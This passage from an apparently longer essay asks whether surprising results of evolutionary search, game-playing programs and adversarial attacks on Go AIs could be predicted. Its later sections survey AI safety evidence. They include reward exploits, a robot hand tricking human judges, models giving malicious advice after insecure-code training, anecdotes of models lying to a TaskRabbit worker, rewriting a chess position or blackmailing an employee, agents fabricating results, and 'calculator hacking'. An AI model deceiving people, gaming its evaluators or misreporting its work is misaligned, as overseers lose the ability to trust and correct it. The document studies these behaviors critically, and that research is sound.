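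The circuit did exactly what the score measured, and as a physical object it obeyed the laws of physics. Any mistake was in engineers' usual model of a chip, which leaves out electromagnetic effects between disconnected parts.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had a similar surprise in an experiment published in 2002. They wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, at 25,000 cycles per second. They made the task harder by leaving out capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the timing. Circuits scored points for producing any signal at all, for matching the target frequency and for keeping it steady. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. It was a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers.

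The scoring was at fault here, since it rated a circuit that did not oscillate steadily as near-perfect. Bird and Layzell could not change the radio waves in their laboratory the way the NERO team had patched its game, but they could have shielded the circuit once they knew it was a receiver.

A defender of the view could reply that Thompson's goal was badly written too. If he wanted a circuit that worked on other chips and at other temperatures, he should have tested it on several chips at several temperatures. Doing so would probably have prevented the problem. But almost any unwelcome result can be explained afterward as a missing requirement. In one anecdote, a lens system performed twice as well as the best known designs but included a lens more than 20 meters thick. Saying that the designers should have limited the thickness helps with the next lens, but it does not show that anyone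 could have listed all the missing requirements in advance.

Other surprises were good solutions. Babak Hodjat, testing a system for evolving programs on many computers at once, gave it a standard problem in which a program must select one of several input signals and pass it on. The system found a solution with fewer rules than seemed possible. Hodjat's team assumed the solution exploited a bug, but when they tested it on every possible input, it was correct every time. It used the order in which the system evaluated its rules. The team was right to check for a bug, as this view recommends, even though there was none.

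In another experiment, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots that had to drive toward a light. A well-known design steers by making small corrections to the left and right, but many of the evolved robots instead spun as they moved toward the light. Although spinning looks inefficient, it worked at higher motor speeds, depended less on differences between individual robots, and was less likely to leave them stuck in a corner. The researchers later found that a very large share of the possible settings produced spinning, while few produced the well-known design because it required a delicate balance. They might have predicted the result by trying a few hundred random settings beforehand. They were surprised because they didn't know how common each kind of solution was, not because of a fault that needed correcting.

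Whether a surprise counts as a fault can also depend on who is describing it. The robot that walked on its elbows came from a search for the fastest six-legged gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The researchers thought it impossible to walk with all six feet in the air, until the search found a robot that flipped onto its back. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which a simulated humanoid fell over and used its hips to slide forward, with its feet hardly touching the ground. They compare it with the six-legged robot, but class it as the exploitation of a weak environment. The researchers had removed a rule that ended each attempt when the humanoid fell, to see what would happen. The difference in classification seems to depend largely on whether one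 sees the result as cheating.

This makes it hard to say what share of surprises come from faults. The view is mostly right about the surprises researchers did not want, which matter most for safety. But it doesn't account for roughly half of the surprises in the largest collection that wasn't limited to failures.

### What patching can and cannot do

A patch does remove the exploit it targets. After patches, Krcah's motionless towers could no longer score well, and NERO's robots stopped climbing the walls. Lehman and colleagues also write that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what behavior a score will produce, though even they sometimes get comical results from a new simulation. A search in a familiar, much-corrected simulator is therefore probably more predictable than the first search in a new one.

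Bugs can go unnoticed through years of use. At the University of Freiburg, an evolutionary algorithm playing the 1980s arcade game Q*bert found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the score climb rapidly. The best score by any program rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had played the game for decades, and even the original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

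Researchers can partly check a repair by repeating the search. If an exploit appears in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. For *p* = 3% this is about 5%, so 100 clean runs are fairly good evidence that exploits occur in fewer than about 3% of runs. This holds only for the same search, with the same simulator, score and running time. A hundred shorter runs of hide-and-seek might have shown no box surfing, because it appeared late in training. Someone also has to recognize the exploit, which Krcah could not do from the scores alone.

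Such repairs are harder when a neural network replaces the simulator. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained one network to imitate the video game Doom and then trained an agent inside the imitation. The agent learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from shooting and made fireballs disappear as they formed, but none of this works in the real game. The imitation was unreliable wherever the agent did something rare in the network's training data, so there was no single line of code to correct.

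Human judges can be fooled too. Researchers at OpenAI asked people to watch video clips and judge whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers prevented this illusion by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, but there may have been other illusions that nobody noticed.

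For these reasons, Dharna and colleagues recommend that developers keep distrusting an objective even after extensive testing. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look for exploits as an adversary would, and to watch the evolved behavior regularly instead of relying on the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording measures of real success separately from the reward, so that people can notice when a program raises the reward without improving real success. These practices make people more likely to catch an exploit, but they don't limit the harm it could do if people miss it. If someone had built a brake from one of Feldt's early solutions, the cable would have applied the enormous force that the simulator recorded as zero.

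## The view that the result can be predicted but not the method

Some of the surprises were good solutions, such as the short program that Hodjat's team wrongly suspected of exploiting a bug, and correcting faults would not have prevented them. Anyone who uses a search to find something better than they could design should expect it to find something they had not thought of. A third view holds that this makes a capable agent's method unpredictable, but that people can still predict what the agent will achieve.

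The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this view, mostly with examples from chess. The article *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, defines its title as being unsure what actions a more capable agent will take but confident of their result. The name refers to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When he once submitted a story about a mind greater than a human's, the editor replied that nobody could write it.

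### Deep Blue

Deep Blue was the IBM chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict its move in every position could play that move themselves, and so would play chess at least as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted all its moves.

The programmers did know what the moves were for. They had written the procedure that chose the moves, and they knew it would choose ones that led toward positions it rated highly, with wins rated highest.

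Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes the first half of the argument. Less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in a domain too complicated for perfect play. Chess is such a domain, with about 10⁴⁷ possible positions according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games. The principle doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, because anyone who knows the basic strategies can play it perfectly, and a superhuman player could not do better.

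A reader of the Arbital article objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get its exact moves. This is true in principle, but Kasparov writes in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the machine evaluated 200 million possible moves per second. A person who needed one second for each would take over six years to reproduce one second of its play. The objection also doesn't refute the argument, because someone who followed the program on paper would be playing as well as Deep Blue.

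An agent can also be hard to predict without being capable. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI may surprise people by searching options that they handle badly, even if it is less competent overall. It suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. Sims did not foresee the falling creatures, but that does not show that the evolutionary algorithm understood movement better than he did.

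### The same forecast with opposite expectations

Arbital also describes an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of its moves, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue would choose each legal move. RandomBlue then picks a move at random with those probabilities. On any turn, your forecast is the same for both opponents, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

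A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose a move available to Deep Blue seems to throw away its queen. You think there is a 10% chance that the move is brilliant and a 90% chance that it is a blunder. Suppose also that Deep Blue always evaluates the move correctly and plays it only if it is brilliant.

| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing the move | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the move is brilliant, given that the opponent played it | 100% | 10% |
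| Chance of a blunder on this turn | 0% | 9% |

If a similar choice came up on each of 40 turns, RandomBlue would have a 2.3% chance (0.91⁴⁰) of finishing the game without a blunder. A move you thought unlikely is therefore a reason to expect a worse result than you had predicted if Deep Blue makes it, but a faster win if RandomBlue does.

Arbital attributes the difference to our lack of "logical omniscience", meaning that we do not know everything that follows from the rules of chess. A perfect reasoner would know whether the queen move was brilliant and could forecast Deep Blue's choice with certainty. A RandomBlue that used this reasoner's forecasts would play exactly like Deep Blue. Our confidence in Deep Blue is partly a belief that its choices depend on facts about the position that we do not know, and a list of move probabilities leaves this out.

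Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you have never visited. You can predict that you will arrive, even though you cannot predict a single turn, as long as your friend wants you to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

Yudkowsky calls this a remarkable situation. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a thermostat is predictable in the same way. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on. The commenter seems right that the result is predictable because the system keeps correcting its course toward a target, which does not require much intelligence. To make this forecast, you have to know the target and know that the system is powerful enough to reach it, which it would not be if the boiler were broken.

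### What a rating predicts

Chess players use Elo ratings to forecast results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a gap of 400 points, this is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, so the stronger player should score about 91 points in 100 games. The forecast is the same whether that player attacks recklessly or defends patiently, and it contains no information about any move.

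The formula also shows that the forecast depends on the gap in ratings. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, however good they are. *Chess and Informatics*, an outline of the history of computer chess, records that Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5, which is a score of 0.58 per game. The programmers could be sure that Deep Blue would choose moves aimed at winning, but they had much less reason to be sure of the result.

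### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The best-known example of a surprising method comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Google estimated that a human player would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* says that the move helped win the game and "upended centuries of traditional wisdom".

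The estimate is about human players, so it is not the probability a well-informed observer would have given of AlphaGo making the move. Lee seems to have found AlphaGo's play less bizarre than the number implies. Motherboard reports that after the game he called it near-perfect and said AlphaGo's moves had never seemed unreasonable. The move may also have depended on chance events in training, as *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues.

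Move 37 supports the claim that the method is unpredictable, but the match as a whole is poor evidence that the result is predictable. AlphaGo won 4–1, and Google wrote that this surprised everyone, including its own team. The team knew AlphaGo's goal but had no experience of how it would do against a player as strong as Lee, since its earlier 5–0 victory had been over the European champion, Fan Hui. Lee won only game four, after playing a move that Google also gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played.

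According to Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, AlphaGo made an early move in game five that looked like a mistake but could have been creative. This ambiguity is a practical problem for the view, because an observer should interpret a strange move as brilliant only if they already have good reason to trust the player, and AlphaGo had just lost a game.

AlphaZero, its successor, started from random play and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, report that in 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. This is an average score of 0.57 per game, or an Elo gap of only about 52 points. Someone who knew this could predict with great confidence that AlphaZero would outscore Stockfish over another 1,000 games, but their best prediction for a single game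 would be a draw.

AlphaZero's style was unfamiliar. It gave up pieces early for advantages that appeared only much later, and in shogi it sometimes moved its king to the center of the board, contrary to established theory. It searched about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, so it was not simply calculating more.

However, experts could have predicted some of the method. Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero rediscovered common human openings and ideas about king safety and pawn structure. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts in its network, although it was trained without human games. Vingean uncertainty allows for this, since Arbital claims only that exact actions are hard to predict. It even suggests that we may be surer of an agent's general strategies than of its final goal. For example, someone who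 found an alien machine containing superconducting cables could guess that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

### Learning the method afterward

People may still be able to learn a method that nobody could predict. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

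To find an idea, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred in some position with a worse sequence that its search had also considered. At each step *t*, the network represents the position by a long list of numbers, which we can call *z*⁺ₜ for the preferred sequence and *z*⁻ₜ for the worse one. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights *v* such that

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*

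so that the weighted total was never lower in the preferred sequence. Many lists satisfy this, so they chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero. The result is a candidate for whatever made the preferred sequence better.

Most candidates were useless or already familiar. The researchers kept a candidate only if practice on examples of it improved an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed about a quarter of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent those ideas better than human games did.

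In one of the positions shown to the grandmasters, White can move a bishop directly to a good square, and the grandmaster who saw the position chose that move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then brings the bishop back to the same square. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, this lets White sacrifice the queen and still have the better game. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

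The grandmasters first tried a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the continuations and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, though one went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Results got better for 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

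This is encouraging but weak evidence. The study had only four participants, and none practiced on unrelated puzzles for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for stranger moves in general. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another puzzle on the same idea afterward.

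The experiment fits Yudkowsky's argument well, because each correct answer both predicted AlphaZero's move and was a move that AlphaZero rated best. As the grandmasters got better at predicting its moves, they necessarily got better at finding the moves it rated best. But some of the best players in the world still failed to predict more than half of the moves after being shown what to look for.

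### Three conditions

Even for a very capable agent, observers can predict the result only if they know the agent's goal. In chess, the rules specify what counts as winning. Sims knew the score that the creatures would maximize, and could have predicted that it would rise. But nobody set a goal for the programs in Tierra, so observers could have predicted little except that programs which copied themselves well would persist. The view therefore applies better to directed search than to open-ended search.

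The rules must also stay fixed, and observers must know what the rules allow. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in the summary of *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. In hide-and-seek, OpenAI's researchers did not realize that the physics of their own simulation allowed box surfing.

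The last condition is that the agent must face opponents like those it has already met. An Elo rating summarizes past games, so it is like the measured performance of Ronald and Sipper's cleaning robot, which the client could rely on in the office where the engineer had tested the robot. Go programs provide the clearest case of a forecast failing because the opponents were different.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

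KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play. When it searches ahead, it plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs to beat it. Each attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker trained this way learns KataGo's weaknesses and doesn't have to become good at Go.

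Training the first attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without searching ahead, by getting KataGo to pass too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

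Researchers trained a second attacker against the protected version of KataGo, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

More searching helped KataGo, but not enough to stop the second attacker. The table gives this attacker's results against KataGo without the passing restriction. A search step, which Go programmers call a visit, is roughly one position examined.

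| KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two rates are imprecise because they come from only 50 games each. But KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 steps, and at 10 million it takes over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer.

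The same attacker loses to human amateurs. Under the Elo formula, its 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, which would make it by far the best Go player in the world. No set of Elo ratings can fit these results, because Elo ranks all players on a single scale, and here amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from records of the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even when the program had a nine-stone head start. Many players had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone discovering the weakness. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was almost useless for predicting how it would do against this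 attacker, though it had predicted results against other ordinary opponents very well.

### How later defenses fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This eventually worked against the existing attacker, which won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 search steps. After Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 steps.

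In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two others. For one, they alternately trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer to see whether the original design was responsible for the vulnerability. They trained new attackers against all three defenses.

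| Defense | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions (December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on attack positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

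The attack in the first row uses a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. All the other attackers used variants of the ring. People find these variants easy to handle once they know the idea, but the defended programs did not generalize from one to the next.

The defenses did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attacker with the 65% win rate won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 steps. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, the attacker that won 81% at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096. Protecting a program against one fixed attacker was also easy, but none of the defended programs could withstand every new attacker. Tseng and colleagues tested networks only up to May 2024, and later ones may do better.

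The vision transformer result suggests that the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it evaluates incorrectly. In theory, idealized forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo became superhuman without reaching one.

### When both sides keep improving

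Knowing the goal is even less informative in coevolution, because the opponent is improving too. If two equally rated populations both gain 400 Elo points, each still has an expected score of 0.5 against the other. The OpenAI researchers knew what the hiders and seekers were trying to do, but they could not tell from this which team would be ahead after 300 million games.

The nine rounds of training by Tseng and colleagues show how the lead can pass from one side to the other. Each new attacker could usually beat the defender it had trained against, at least when the defender searched little. The next defender, using at least 16 search steps, could usually beat that attacker. To predict the winner, an observer would have needed to know which side had trained last and roughly how much the defender would search.

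Both attackers and defenders could generally beat opponents from all earlier rounds, so an observer could still have predicted that the latest version of either side would do well against its old rivals. But nobody could have predicted from the goals alone which side would be winning when the experiment stopped.

### What follows for safety

Confidence that an agent will achieve its goal is reassuring only if the goal is the one people intended. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an agent has the intended goal and a 10% chance that it has a harmful one. If better training raises its chance of achieving whatever goal it has from 50% to 99%, the chance of the intended result rises from 45% to about 89%, but the chance of the harmful result also rises, from 5% to about 10%. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* calls being able to predict an agent's success but not its specific actions a major challenge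 in dealing with a superintelligence that may have the wrong goals.

When a program exploits a misspecified goal, as Sims's falling creatures did, it scores well, as predicted, but the designer is still disappointed.

Even a forecaster who knows the right goal can predict only that the outcome will satisfy it. Yudkowsky points out that "Kasparov wins" describes a vast number of final positions, and a forecaster has no idea which of them will occur. This does not matter in chess, where all wins are equally good, but elsewhere the differences between two successful outcomes can matter a great deal. The passenger can predict that the car will reach the airport, but the driver may still run a red light or injure a cyclist on the way. Such side effects are part of the method, which people cannot predict according to this view.

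A defender of this view could reply that the goal should include side effects. A driver who wants to arrive without hurting anyone will choose a different route or speed, and a passenger who knows this can predict a safe journey. This reply works for a human friend, who already cares about cyclists. The designers of an AI system, however, would have to anticipate which side effects to include, and the history of evolutionary algorithms suggests that they will miss some.

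They can also restrict the methods available, as Deep Blue's programmers did by letting it choose only among legal chess moves.

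## How far a collection of anecdotes can serve as evidence

Defenders of all three views argue from stories about particular searches, many of them from the collection by Lehman and colleagues. The collection's strength as evidence depends on how its stories were gathered.

The organizers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions, chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and made the contributors of those stories coauthors. The accounts are first-hand, and the organizers describe them as fact-checked, so there is little reason to doubt that the events happened. The stories represent the work of more than 50 researchers, so surprises are not limited to one laboratory or program.

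Before the organizers could select a story, a researcher had to notice something odd, remember it, see the call for anecdotes and think the story worth telling. This process favors striking results. A call for anecdotes gives nobody a reason to report a search that did roughly what they expected.

Suppose that the people on those mailing lists had run 10,000 experiments. If 1% of the experiments surprised someone, there were 100 stories to tell, and the organizers received nearly all of them. If 10% did, there were 1,000 stories, and the organizers received fewer than one in ten. Either rate could produce 90 submissions. In general, if *N* is the number of experiments, *s* the share that surprised someone and *r* the share of surprises that people reported, then

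*N* × *s* × *r* = 90

If *N* is 10,000, *s* could be anything from 0.9%, if people reported every surprise, to 100%, if they reported fewer than one in a hundred. The 10,000 is an invented figure, because nobody knows the real one. The collection therefore proves that surprises happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

Published papers do not show how often surprises occur either. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually report their final, successful experiments as if they had run no others, so someone who relied on papers alone would underestimate how common surprises are. Relying on the anecdotes would probably lead to an overestimate.

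Researchers can also miss a surprise. Carole Knibbe was studying simulated genomes for a PhD when she met the bioinformatician Laurent Duret in a corridor. She told him that her only clear result was trivial, which was that genome size varied with the mutation rate in both the coding and non-coding parts of the genome. Duret replied that the non-coding result was a scoop. No existing model had predicted it. Without that conversation, Knibbe might never have had a story to submit.

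Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they experience surprise. This would improve on collecting anecdotes because people with nothing remarkable to report would answer too, but it would still rely on researchers' own accounts of what they expected.

### Remembered expectations

Besides warning readers about hindsight bias, Lehman and colleagues argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise.

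Some recent evidence supports the warning. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write insecure computer code without telling the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The blog post *on emergent misalignment* quotes Evans as saying that these researchers found the real results highly surprising. After publication, some people on Twitter said they had expected the results.

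Evans described this to the careers organization 80,000 Hours as "a little survey". It also didn't include the people on Twitter, some of whom may really have expected the result. But the method is good, because people who don't know which results are real can't be influenced by hindsight. Researchers could also use it on the older anecdotes, with people who have never heard them.

The argument about experimenters is only partly convincing. Experimenters can tell when they are surprised, but Sims's creatures fell over in the early 1990s and the collection appeared in 2018. By then, contributors had to remember what they had expected, and their memories can be doubted for the same reasons as the hide-and-seek team's.

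Some remembered expectations are at least specific. Thomas Ray thought he might have to tinker with Tierra for years before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time the program ran without crashing. If Ray had recorded this forecast in a dated notebook, anyone could check that it failed.

### When one case is enough

AI safety researchers sometimes reply that the frequency hardly matters. In the same interview, Evans says that a model that tries to sabotage its users' research 5% of the time is completely unacceptable, so the exact rate matters less for safety than for science. One case is also enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. A single robot vibrating across the ground was enough to show that Cheney's simulator gave robots free energy.

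The reply fails when someone has to decide which precautions are worth their cost. Suppose a precaution costs $1,000 per run and would certainly prevent a failure that costs $1 million. It is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 1 in 1,000, but a single known failure shows only that the chance is above zero. The precaution is probably worthwhile if the failure occurred once in 200 runs, and probably not if it occurred once in a million.

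A single case is more persuasive when the failure is more serious. If the loss were $1 billion, the threshold would fall to one in a million, so a single failure in a million runs would be enough to take the precaution seriously. The person deciding would still need to know roughly how many runs there were.

### Ape language and AI scheming

A single case is also weak evidence if people disagree about what it is an example of. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) make this criticism of research on AI "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

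The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which became famous as evidence that she could combine signs to make new meanings. But she could also have been naming the water and then the bird. Her trainers recorded the most impressive examples without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had begun as an enthusiast, documented every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. The full record showed that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim with the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and mostly repeated the words for "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". After Terrace published these results, funders withdrew from the field.

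Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in a well-known story about GPT-4, which supposedly decided to hire a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. In another study, researchers counted unexpected chess moves as hacking because a model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model might just have played badly. They accept the study's claim that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.

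They recommend that researchers report how often a behavior occurred and under what conditions, and consider registering their plans in advance. They also anticipate the objection that anecdotes are enough for studying worst cases. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of calls can show which.

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticized papers agreed that claims about how *likely* a behavior is require control conditions and repeatable measurements, but argued that single examples can support other claims. One clear example can show that a model is capable of a behavior if the behavior is too sophisticated to happen by chance, and one violation is enough to disprove a developer's claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher also rejected a complaint about an experiment in which a model blackmailed an employee.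 Summerfield and colleagues had written that the experiment's designers admitted to closing off the model's other options, but the researcher said the designers had prominently described it as a stress test that did not represent normal use.

This criticism applies less to the evolution anecdotes than to Washoe's "water bird." People used Washoe's signs to argue for a hidden ability, whereas the claim about Sims's creatures is only that they fell over and scored well, which anyone can see in the simulation. The two sets of stories are equally weak evidence of how often such behavior occurs.

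Emergent misalignment is a real effect, but measuring how often it occurs showed that it is much less common than the best-known examples suggested. The original study featured eight questions that its researchers had chosen afterward because the answers were interesting. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that the model gave misaligned answers to these about 20% of the time, compared with 6% for 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 other models they tested showed it consistently.

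Even 6% is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular opinions about aesthetics. An automated judge rated 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned. The two figures come from different models and different judges, so they are not strictly comparable. But some of what looks like misalignment may result from unusual training of any kind, or from how researchers score the answers.

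### Forecasts recorded in advance

In a better study, the designers would list the outcomes they can imagine before the search begins, give each a probability, and add one for "something important that is not on this list". Nobody had thought of box surfing, so OpenAI's team could have recorded a forecast that covered it only through that last entry. Outsiders who know the rules but have not worked on the system would make their own forecasts. Afterward, the researchers would score all the forecasts on every run, including the unremarkable ones.

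A common measure is the *Brier score*. If *pᵢ* is the probability a forecaster gave to outcome *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, the score over *n* forecasts is

*B* = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. An outcome given a 5% chance adds only 0.0025 to the sum if it does not happen, but about 0.90 if it does.

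Good forecasters should still be surprised sometimes. If a team gives each of 200 outcomes a 5% probability and ten of them happen, its forecasts were exactly right on average, but it would still have ten surprising anecdotes to contribute to a collection. Readers would need the full record of forecasts and outcomes to judge how well the team understood its system.

Researchers have begun to record forecasts like these, though mostly for language models. Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the coauthors answered a survey about what the AI agents would do. They knew how the agents worked but not which research questions the agents would get. Seven expected the agents to report results selectively or commit similar statistical abuses, six expected them to fabricate results, and four expected an agent to misreport or lie about an experiment.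 Their estimates of the chance that an agent would meet the highest standard of success ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Their expectations differed so much that the same result could surprise one coauthor but not another.

Even experts may struggle to predict AI research results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 researchers to predict which of two AI methods had worked better in published tests. Each prediction combined the votes of five people who knew the topic. These predictions were right for 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as guessing. A language model trained on earlier results got 29 right. The sample is small, the pairs were deliberately difficult, and the question was about performance, not strange behavior. Still, the result is a reason for caution when an expert says that an outcome was predictable.

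In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied misbehavior directly. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on given data would make a specific failure, such as flattery or deception, more common. They had already done the training, but the AI systems that made the forecasts did not see the results for the tested models.

Chen and colleagues took pairs of cases in which the failure became more common in only one, and checked how often the forecaster gave that one the higher probability. Guessing would succeed half the time. Leading AI models that read only the question and samples of the data succeeded 48% to 65% of the time, and a system built for the task succeeded 80% of the time. That system's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.134. The failure became more common in about 22% of the test cases, and a forecaster who said 22%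 every time would have scored about 0.17.

This is a clear improvement, although the researchers measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what the models do in real conversations. Unlike a collection of anecdotes, the study also includes the 78% of cases in which the failure did not become more common.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave in actual use. They took conversations between people and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Their forecast for each kind of misbehavior was the share of these replies that contained it. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the real figures, although they had updated the method after the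 model's release.

Over several releases, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time when the rate of some misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Where they could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, the forecasts were right 92% of the time and the tests 54%. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

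Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior, beyond those already listed, would appear in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. An automated audit of real conversations found none. How reassuring this is depends on how well the audit detects new behaviors. The main evidence that it can detect them is that it found calculator hacking, which was new at the time, when the researchers tested it on simulated conversations with an earlier model.

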